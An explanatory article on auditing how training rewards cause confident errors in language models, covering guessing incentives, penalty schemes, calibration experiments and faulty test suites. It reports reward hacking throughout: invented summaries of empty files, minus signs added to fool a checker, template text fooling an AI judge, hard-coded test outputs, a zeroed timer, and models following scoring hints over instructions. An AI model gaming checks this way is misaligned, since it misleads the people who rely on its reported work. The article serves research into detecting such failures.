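# Auditing training incentives to find the cause of a confident model error

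## Confident errors, their possible causes and the rewards used in training

A confident error is a false answer, or a false claim of completed work, that a language model gives without any sign of doubt. Investigators usually start from the output, which often fits several explanations equally well. In an incentive audit, they also examine what the model's training rewarded and ask whether those rewards made such errors more likely.

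Suppose a user gives a model a folder of articles, one of which is an empty file, and asks for a summary of each. The model returns a summary for every file. The one for the empty file is as fluent as the others, but its topic, findings and closing sentence are all invented, and nothing in the reply indicates that the file was empty. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 did much the same.

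There are at least three candidates for the immediate cause, meaning whatever went wrong in this particular response. The model may have lacked the information and filled the gap with the sort of text that usually follows a file name like that one. It may have misread "summarise each file" as a demand for one paragraph per file, whatever the file contains. Or it may have tried to satisfy the grader, since if a script is going to check for the right number of summaries in the right format, an invented paragraph will pass and an honest note about an empty file might not.

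All three causes lead to the same text. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *AutoMonitor-Bench* while collecting test cases for programs that monitor models for misbehaviour. They write that with naturally occurring failures, it is "often difficult to determine whether an error reflects genuine gaming or simple ...". To get around this, they planted loopholes in the tasks and labelled a response as gaming only when two domain experts agreed.

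The reasoning that many models write out before answering is of limited help in finding the cause of an error. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems with an answer checker that they had deliberately designed to accept any negative number as well as the correct answer. The models learned to work through a problem as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the result. Their written reasoning was almost indistinguishable from normal reasoning, so someone who saw only one of these solutions would probably think the model had made a sign error by accident.

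### Stages of training and sources of reward

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer fits a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from this stage, as do the gaps in that knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained on an error-free corpus would still produce falsehoods, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, the pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Pretraining can therefore explain some confident errors without any reward being involved.

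In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. Faulty examples can teach the model an error directly. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a case from OLMo 2, a family of open models. Some training prompts mentioned an explicit date cutoff, and training on them caused the model to make up a cutoff date for its own knowledge. The developers filtered those prompts out of one version of the data.

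In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a score, called the training reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Even modest research can involve many scored answers. Each run in *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) had 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, for a total of nearly 77,000. Some developers first use preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. The open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning in that order, on data covering maths, code, instruction following and general conversation. Preference tuning often involves no explicit score, but an audit has to cover it too, because someone still decides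 which answer counts as better.

Rewards come from three main sources. One is a verifier, a program such as a test suite or an answer checker that decides whether an output earns reward. OLMo 2's developers used the simplest version, which rewards an answer if it matches a known mathematical solution or satisfies an explicit constraint in the instruction. A verifier checks only what somebody programmed it to check. A false pass occurs when it accepts wrong or incomplete work, such as an invented summary that passes a format check.

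Human raters are a second source. They score answers or choose between them, and they can only reward what they notice. For example, a rater who doesn't open the empty file has no reason to mark the summary down. Raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

People can't read tens of thousands of answers per run, so developers train a reward model, a model that learns from human or AI judgements to score outputs during training. It approximates those judgements, and it can pick up features that merely tend to accompany good answers; Wang and colleagues give text style and answer length as examples. Other developers use a general-purpose language model as the judge. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a failure of this method in training a model to propose scientific ideas. The judge compared each proposal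 with the abstract of the real paper. The model learned to submit empty template text along the lines of "your detailed explanation here", and the judge filled in the missing idea, found that it matched the abstract, and gave the maximum score of 1. Average reward stayed near zero for the first six passes through the data, then rose sharply and settled close to the maximum by the eleventh. On a chart, this looks like real improvement at the task. The researchers discovered the problem by reading samples that had scored 1.

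A single model may be trained with all of these rewards, on different tasks. An auditor therefore has to find out which reward applied to tasks like the one that went wrong.

### Immediate cause and training cause

The training cause of an error is the feature of training that made such responses more likely. An error can have both a training cause and an immediate cause, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen separated four questions about an animal's behaviour, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) restates them for AI systems. The two that matter here are what mechanism inside the machine causes the behaviour, and by what engineering methods (training data, benchmarks and so on) the machine acquired it. A Macmillan textbook chapter, *45.1 Tinbergen’s Questions*, uses birdsong to show that different answers to "Why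 does a bird sing?" can all be correct.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The three different dates strongly suggest that the model had no date to recall, so missing knowledge looks like the immediate cause of the error. But missing knowledge doesn't explain why the model answered at all, when it had been told to reply only if it knew. Kalai and colleagues point to accuracy-only grading as an explanation, which gives credit for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model graded this way has some chance of scoring if it guesses and none if it abstains (declines to answer or admits ignorance).

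So the model can lack the fact and also have learned to guess, but the evidence that it learned to guess is weaker. Kalai and colleagues argue from how the field's tests score models in general, and they did not examine DeepSeek's training records, so the learned habit is a plausible hypothesis for this model. The model may also have misread the instruction "if you know", in addition to lacking the fact.

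*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) likewise treats the main explanations for false output as complementary. One concerns how developers train and score models, and another concerns the human preference for agreeable answers. A third rests on a mathematical argument that every language model must produce false output on some possible inputs. If that argument is right, some errors will occur under any reward scheme, and an auditor should not expect to find an incentive behind every error.

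The claim that training made a behaviour more likely is about the model's history, and it is much weaker than the claim that the model is pursuing reward, which is about its aims. Alex Turner drew this distinction in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he wrote that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". On this view, reward alters the network during training, and the resulting model need not have reward as a goal or represent it at all. A model trained on thousands of format-checked tasks might simply have acquired the habit of filling every slot. It would then invent a summary of an empty file even in an ordinary chat where no checker is present.

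Researchers use the term reward hacking, or specification gaming, when a system scores well by a route its designers did not intend, whatever its motive. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner argues that the observed cases almost all involve unintended solutions, such as code that hard-codes the expected test outputs, rather than a system trying to raise the reward number for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment that nudged Claude towards editing its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

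Some replies to Turner partly disagree. One commenter thinks that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 really does "want" to solve the task, in some weak sense, and will do odd new things that training never explicitly rewarded. The commenter adds that "the task", as the model treats it, is closer to the reward than to what people intended. Another describes a system that had to minimise a program's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero, and doubts that the distinction between the two kinds of behaviour is natural. These are fair points, and the boundary is probably blurry. An audit mostly doesn't need a sharp one, because it can show that training raised the rate of an error without a theory of the model's goals.

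A model's ability to explain a loophole in its grader does not prove that the model has used it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured how well models could describe what an evaluator would accept and, separately, how often they exploited the evaluator. Instruction tuning appeared to strengthen the ability to describe, while safety behaviour partly limited the exploitation.

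### The order of an incentive audit

An incentive audit asks five questions:

1. Is the answer really wrong?
2. What did the training reward favour?
3. Did training teach the error?
4. Does what the model learned carry over to the setting where the error occurred?
5. Which immediate cause fits best?

This order saves work because an early answer can end the inquiry. A supposed error may be a fault in the answer key, or the request may have been impossible to understand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes checks of this kind on its developers' own coding tasks. When every attempt at a task failed, model-based judges investigated whether the task was truly hard, the requirements were unclear, the environment was broken or the grading was at fault. Other judges checked whether passing attempts had exploited gaps in the tests.

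If the error is real, the auditor checks whether the invented summary would have scored higher in training than a statement that the file was empty. If the honest statement would have scored at least as well, the incentive explanation is much weaker.

Even if the invented summary would have scored higher, that does not show that training taught the model to invent. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared verifiers of varying quality and found that a more accurate verifier did not always produce a better model, although very weak ones could do harm. A flawed reward can therefore have little effect on the model. The model may also have made the error before it was trained on that reward. For this reason, *Which Loopholes Get Found* counts as hacking only the rise in exploited errors from step 0 of training, and excludes mistakes the judge already accepted at the start. To make the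 same comparison on another model, an auditor needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at particular points in its training.

Rewards are tied to particular tasks, so a habit that a model picked up on coding problems may or may not carry over to summarising articles. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, warns that published rates of reward hacking are specific to the task and to the software around the model, and should not be pooled into one figure.

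The immediate cause comes last because the earlier steps change how likely each candidate is. Further tests can then help. Wang and colleagues count a response as hacking if it earns reward with the loophole in place and fails without it. This shows that the score depended on the loophole, but not that the model was looking for one.

### Why a pattern supports more than a single error

A claim that training caused an error is a claim about how often such errors occur, which a single error cannot show. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a version of the same model after reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Either model could have produced the one exploit an investigator is examining. The more than twentyfold difference appears only over many runs, and even then the survey calls the comparison only suggestive about the effect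 of training.

The empty-file incident alone is compatible with every candidate cause, but the causes predict different patterns across many errors. Errors from missing knowledge should cluster on obscure facts, whether or not anyone is grading, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays implies. Errors from misread instructions should cluster on certain phrasings and become less common when someone rewords the request. If the model is trying to satisfy the grader, its errors should be common where checks are loose and the prompt mentions them. To test these predictions on the empty-file case, an auditor can change the file name, reword the request and remove any mention of a checking script, one at a time, and count the invented summaries after each change.

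In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers gave versions of o3 a small task in which a hint about the scoring conflicted with the direct instruction, and recorded how often the model followed the hint. Across many rewordings, a checkpoint from late in reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than either an early checkpoint or the released o3. It sometimes continued to do so after increasingly emphatic instructions to stop. The researchers write that "in any single example, it can seem like the model is just genuinely confused," but plain confusion is a poor explanation for this behavior. As for the model's motive, one of the researchers concludes in a comment that "we can't tell what it is".

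The counting needs some care, because a hundred samples of one badly worded prompt are mostly evidence about that prompt. *EvalSafetyGap* asks anyone reporting reward hacking to state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, whether the model could inspect the tests, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once someone closes the loophole.

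## Checking whether training rewarded guessing

Accuracy-only grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so guessing never scores worse on average. If the training reward worked this way on questions like the one the model got wrong, training favoured guessing on them, and the auditor can then check whether the model learned to guess.

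### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, the incentive to guess comes from comparing answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question it is unsure about, five guesses and three versions of "I don't know". One guess happens to be right and scores 1, while the other seven answers score 0. The training algorithm makes the correct guess more likely and the other answers, including the abstentions, less likely. Over thousands of questions, this should make abstention rarer.

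If all five guesses are wrong, all eight answers score 0 and the algorithm doesn't reinforce any of them over the others. So the pressure to guess is very weak for something like an unknown birthday, where a random date is right about once in 365 attempts. If the reward caused a model to make up birthdays, the model probably learned to guess on questions where guesses are right more often, then did the same with birthdays.

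A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a developer wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t. The developer can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to abstain. The table gives the expected score for answering under three penalties. Abstaining scores 0 in every case.

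| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent scheme in which a wrong answer loses no points and an abstention earns t points. If t is 0.75, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

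The threshold works only if the model can judge its own chance of being right. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves the rule assuming that the model's confidence is accurate. A model that puts its chance at 90% when it is really 50% will answer under a penalty of 3 and lose an average of one point per answer. An auditor who finds a penalty in the training reward therefore can't conclude that the model will abstain when it should.

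### Errors that pretraining produces

Kalai and colleagues set out their argument in the 2025 preprint and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. The argument has two parts, one about pretraining and one about evaluation.

The pretraining part rests on a link between writing true statements and recognising them. Any language model can be used to sort a collection of statements, half valid and half random errors, by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this sorting task. Sorting is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as with spelling. But a model that hasn't seen a particular birthday has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

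For facts such as birthdays, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a lower limit on the error rate. This limit is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the data. Facts seen once help predict errors because they indicate how many facts the data lacks. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a net are the only ones of their species, about a fifth of further catches should belong to species not yet in the net. Similarly, a corpus with many birthdays that appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, has probably missed many others. The figure of 20% of birthdays comes from applying this limit to data in which 20% of birthdays appear once.

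The exact limit is the singleton rate minus some corrections. One correction depends on the amount of data. By the formula in the article, it is about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and about half a point for a billion, so the limit is weak for small datasets. Another depends on how far the model's probabilities are from those of its training text. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no false statements, and the limit would not apply to it because it would no longer resemble its training text. The limit therefore applies to a model that has just finished pretraining, and later training can bring the error rate below it. Kalai and colleagues write in OpenAI's summary of the work that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

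Some confident errors don't fit the singleton account. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training data. But they have often invented book and article references, even though authors, publishers and libraries widely repeat the real ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores such information less well than a database would. An auditor who finds errors on well-documented facts has to consider poor storage as well as guessing.

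### Benchmark scores and training rewards

For the second part of their argument, on evaluation, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

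They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5. (Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, but the experiment code is public.)

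Judging models on accuracy alone gives developers a reason to reject changes that reduce false answers. In one experiment, Kalai and colleagues had a model answer each question twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the check improved the score under a 1-point penalty for wrong answers from 0.43 to 0.52 but cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who compared the two versions only on accuracy would reject the check.

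Most public benchmarks reward guessing, but this doesn't establish what any particular model was trained on. Benchmarks influence a model indirectly, when developers use the scores to choose between datasets, algorithms or finished models, whereas a training reward acts on the model itself, one answer at a time. A developer can penalise errors in training and still publish accuracy figures, and GPT-5-mini's high abstention rate shows that a model can be cautious even when most benchmarks reward guessing. An auditor therefore needs evidence about the training reward.

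Accuracy-only rewards are the usual choice for models trained to reason at length before answering. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, write that almost all successful applications of reinforcement learning to reasoning reward correctness alone. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) still calls such a reward "a standard choice". This is a good reason to suspect accuracy-only grading in a reasoning model, but a particular developer may use a different reward on some or all tasks.

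An auditor with access to the grading code can check directly whether training rewarded guessing. The simplest test is to take a training question similar to the one that went wrong and submit a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". If the wrong answer and "I don't know" get the same score, the grading is accuracy-only for that question. The auditor should submit "I don't know" in the format the training prompt asked for, since some graders might otherwise penalize it for a missing answer field and score it below a wrong answer.

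The training questions matter too. Some datasets include questions for which "not enough information" is the correct answer, so a model can score by declining to choose. If there were many of these, training rewarded some forms of abstention even though the grader only checked correctness. A developer's published policy can't show whether training rewarded guessing. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's policy ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it gives no numbers, so it doesn't set a threshold for how confident a model should be before answering.

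### Experiments that changed the reward

Two groups have trained copies of the same model with different rewards and compared the results. Both studied stated confidence rather than abstention. They asked each copy for the probability that its answer was right, and measured calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it says 70%.

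Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba that had been through pretraining only. They trained one copy with a correctness-only reward. For another copy they subtracted the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, so that the reward became

1 − (q − 1)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

where q is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 90% confidence costs 0.81 points, and the same answer at 10% costs 0.01. If the true chance of being right is p, the best policy is to state q = p, and the expected reward is then p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best to pick the answer most likely to be right.

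The training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested the models on similar questions and on six unrelated datasets. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate.

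| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The two trained copies gave about the same number of wrong answers on HotpotQA, but they differed in whether they showed any doubt, which determines whether an error is a confident one. Changing the reward also mattered more than changing the prompt. When the researchers told the model rewarded only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

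The model rewarded only for correctness had a Brier score of 0.37 on HotpotQA, the same as its share of wrong answers, and both figures were 0.46 on the other datasets. A model that claimed to be 100% sure of nearly every answer would produce this match. But the reward never favoured claims of certainty, because the model stated no confidence during training. The researchers asked for it only at test time. The overconfidence therefore looks like a side effect that nothing in the reward corrected.

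Tan and colleagues compared a wider range of rewards in July 2026. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) on four datasets, two mathematical and two based on HotpotQA, and ran smaller sets of experiments on Qwen 3 (4B) and Google's Gemma 4 (E2B). Each reward had one formula for right answers and another for wrong answers, and these formulas could depend on the model's stated confidence. The correctness-only reward, which ignores confidence, generally produced the most overconfident models. On one of the maths datasets, where they plotted confidence against success, the Brier-based reward of Damani and colleagues produced a well-calibrated model. Its accuracy on medium-difficulty questions from that dataset was only slightly lower, at 74.8% compared with 75.5% for the correctness-only reward.

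Their theory also connects these rewards to the guessing threshold. Averaging the penalty scheme over every threshold t from 0 to 1, with more weight on low thresholds, produces a reward for stated confidence. If the weight is 2(1 − t), that reward is exactly the Brier-based one above. A model trained on it is in effect trained on all the penalties at once, and it scores best by stating its real chance of being right.

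Giving calibration too much weight in a training reward encourages the model to give up on hard questions. If the Brier score counts double, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p(2p − 1), where p is the model's chance of being correct. This is negative for any p below one half, while the model can get 0 by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 this way on the harder version of HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On the second maths dataset, it fell almost to zero. Some models trained with rewards of this kind ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. An auditor who finds a confidence term in a training reward should therefore check its weight.

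These experiments are limited evidence about commercial models. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and each question had one answer that the grader marked right or wrong. Tan and colleagues warn that grading mistakes could distort the confidence a model learns to state. Their results for Qwen 3 on maths did not fit the pattern, which they attribute to the many answers in an invalid format. Both groups measured stated confidence, so the results provide little evidence about how often a model rewarded only for correctness would decline to answer when nobody asks it for a number.

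### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose a test that needs no access to the training reward. In an open-rubric evaluation, each question includes its scoring rule, such as 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong answer and 0 for "I don't know". The tester asks the same questions with several different penalties for wrong answers and checks whether the abstention rate changes.

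They tried this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the SimpleQA questions and thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. When the prompt announced a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score under that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the adjustment was too small under penalties of 3 and 9, where all four models had negative scores and would have done better to abstain on every question.

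The effect was larger for GPT-5-mini. When the model was told in the prompt that errors carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of the additional answers was right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it couldn't answer. One sentence in the prompt can therefore greatly change how many confident errors the same model makes.

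An auditor can use the test on questions a model got wrong. If the model abstains on them once the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers, it had some information about its own uncertainty but did not use it by default, as one would expect if it had learned to guess. If it gives the same wrong answers whatever the penalty, the result is harder to interpret. The model may lack information about its uncertainty, or its habit of answering may be too strong for the instruction to override.

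A clear response to the penalty is evidence of how the model behaves now, but it doesn't show that a reward produced the behaviour. A model might answer by default for other reasons and still follow an instruction to be careful. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty in real requests, so the auditor should always record how often the model abstains without one.

### What an incentive to guess predicts

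If accuracy-only grading trained a model to guess, the model should rarely abstain, even on questions where its answers are usually wrong. Its errors should cluster on rare facts, because it has to guess at those. And if it can estimate its own uncertainty, it should abstain more when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers.

Rewarding guesses gives no reason to expect an assertive tone. A grader that only compares the final answer with a key gives the same point to "It was 3 July" and to "I'm not sure, but possibly 3 July", so training on that grader alone would encourage answering without discouraging expressions of doubt. If the errors under investigation stand out for their confident wording, the auditor should look for a reward for that wording, which is more likely to come from human raters or a reward model.

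The incentive to guess also doesn't explain some confident errors well, such as the invented summary of an empty file. A guessed date might be right, but no summary of an empty file is correct, so a grader that checked the content properly would never reward one. The habit of answering everything might have spread from factual questions to summaries, but a more direct explanation would be that a format check wrongly passed invented summaries.

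### Whether pretraining alone explains the errors

Pretraining alone might explain the error, even if training never rewarded guessing. Pretraining already produces errors on rare facts, and a model that imitates ordinary text will usually complete "Adam Kalai was born on" with a date. An auditor should therefore expect a cluster of errors on rare facts whether or not guessing was rewarded. Such a cluster suggests that the model probably lacked the facts, and sampling the same questions repeatedly could help confirm this, but neither finding does much to explain why the model answered anyway.

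The experiment by Damani and colleagues partly supports the objection. Before any reward was applied, their base model got 40% of the HotpotQA questions right but was about 93% confident on average, assuming nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence. Correctness-only training raised its average confidence to about 100%. Most of the overconfidence therefore came before the reward, whose main fault was failing to correct it. The Brier-based reward largely removed the overconfidence on the same kind of question, so pretraining had not made it permanent.

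Some evidence suggests that the reward can also make models worse at abstaining. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a set of tests that includes unanswerable questions, as finding that training for reasoning often reduced a model's ability to abstain appropriately. Such training usually changes the data and the style of answer along with the reward, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the reward caused.

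To distinguish the two explanations, an auditor could train two copies of the same pretrained model on the same questions, rewarding one only for correctness and penalising the other more for errors than for abstentions. The auditor could then test both copies and the original on equally rare facts, without stating any penalty, and count abstentions and confident errors. If the facts were not equally rare, a difference in what the models know could look like a difference in willingness to guess.

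If the correctness-only copy abstains less than the original and makes more confident errors, the reward made the problem worse. If it matches the original while the penalised copy does better, pretraining produced the errors and the chosen reward did not remove them. An auditor could call that choice a contributing cause, as long as the report says that the errors predate the reward training. If all three models behave alike, changing the penalty made no difference, and the auditor should look elsewhere for the training cause.

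## Checking whether wrong work could pass the tests

When a coding model reports that it has fixed a bug and a hidden test then fails, the model may have made a confident error, but sometimes the fix is correct and the test is wrong. The auditor should first check whether the fix is wrong. If it is, the auditor should ask whether similar work would have passed the tests used in training.

### Correct work that fails a test

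SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks taken from the history of open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and a copy of the code, writes a fix without seeing the tests, and succeeds only if every test passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, which the company chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need, and in another 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned.

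One of the tasks is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails before the tests check what it does. In another task, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model often failed them. The faulty tasks number 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the true figure could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the rest. But the 59.4% is still relevant to someone investigating a supposed error, because they also start from a failure, and faulty tests are more common among failures.

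OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate audit of the full set, which estimated that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable.

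In some SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the tests cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two groups. A missing test may be harder for reviewers to notice than one that demands too much.

Training data has the same problem. SWE-Gym is a collection of similar tasks for training coding models. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that 1,091 of its 2,265 tasks, or 48%, reject a correct fix. Two AI models reviewed the tasks. To flag a task, a model had to write an alternative fix that followed the description, and the tests had to reject that fix when they ran. The two models agreed on 963 of the 1,091 tasks. An auditor can use the same method on a single disputed error.

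Checkers for maths answers can also reject correct work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. One of these studies examined 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct, usually rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Unit tests, which check code by running it, more often accept code that is wrong.

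### How to audit for false passes

Once the auditor has confirmed that the error is real, an audit for false passes takes five steps:

1. Choose training tasks like the one that went wrong and sample several answers to each, preferably from a checkpoint saved before reinforcement learning.
2. Score the answers with the reward used in training, and keep those that pass.
3. Score these again with stronger tests, or with tests that the model never saw.
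4. Read the answers that now fail, and decide whether the answer or the stronger test is at fault.
5. Count the confirmed false passes on each task.

For the second step, the auditor needs the whole reward, which may include more than the tests. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* describes giving zero reward to submissions that passed the tests but that a model-based judge classed as successful hacks. An auditor who reran only the tests would overestimate how much wrong work earned reward.

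In an invented example with four short programming exercises and 16 sampled answers to each, 40 of the 64 answers pass the training tests.

| Exercise | Passed training tests | Of these, failed stronger tests | Confirmed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse a date | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Merge two lists | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Find the median | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| Remove duplicates | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 12 | 9 |

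Twelve of the 40 passing answers fail the stronger tests, so the suspected false-pass rate is 30%. The auditor reads all twelve and clears three. One merged the lists in an order that the request allowed but the stronger test didn't, another was correct but too slow for a very long list, and the third failed on an input that the request had ruled out. The other nine are confirmed false passes, a rate of 22.5%.

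Eight of the nine are on the median exercise. Its training tests use only odd-length lists, so a program that always returns the middle item passes even though it is wrong for even-length lists. These eight are good evidence that the reward would have accepted the error under investigation if that error is a function that mishandles even-length lists. The overall rate of 22.5% has little bearing on an unrelated error, such as one in parsing dates.

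The zero for dates is weak evidence because it comes from only 12 passing answers, so the true rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% interval). The stronger tests also have gaps. Failing a check is evidence that an answer is wrong, but passing one shows only that the check found no fault (*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, 2026).

An auditor can find more gaps in the tests by having a model search for wrong answers that pass than by sampling ordinary answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a single attempt found an incorrect fix that passed on 18.4% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, and repeated attempts raised this to 28.5%. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) lists 9 exploitable tasks out of 112 in DeepSWE 1.1, a newer benchmark. On one of them, a passing program stores its index in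 the memory of the running process, so it can decode data only in the process that encoded it. But a search shows only that wrong work could pass. Sampling also shows whether the model tends to produce such work without being asked, which matters more for explaining an error.

The method works for tasks other than code. For the invented summary of an empty file, the auditor would sample replies to similar requests, keep those that pass the format check, and look among them for summaries of empty files.

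### What a leaky test suite did in training

Finding false passes in a test suite doesn't show how they affect a model that trains on it. Zhang (2026) tested that effect in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a preregistered study, committing to the main predictions and analyses before collecting the data. The main model, a small coding model named Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, trained on 250 short Python exercises from the public MBPP set. In one group of runs, the model earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per exercise. In the other, it had to pass a replacement suite of about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, and only the tests differed.

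Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers to each exercise and calculated what share of the passing answers failed the replacement tests. This check took little compute and predicted well where suspected false passes would earn reward during training. The rank correlation between the two was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the exercises came in exactly the same order, and 0.79 after Zhang controlled for difficulty. Suspected false passes made up 45.9% of rewarded answers on the 77 exercises that the check had flagged, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

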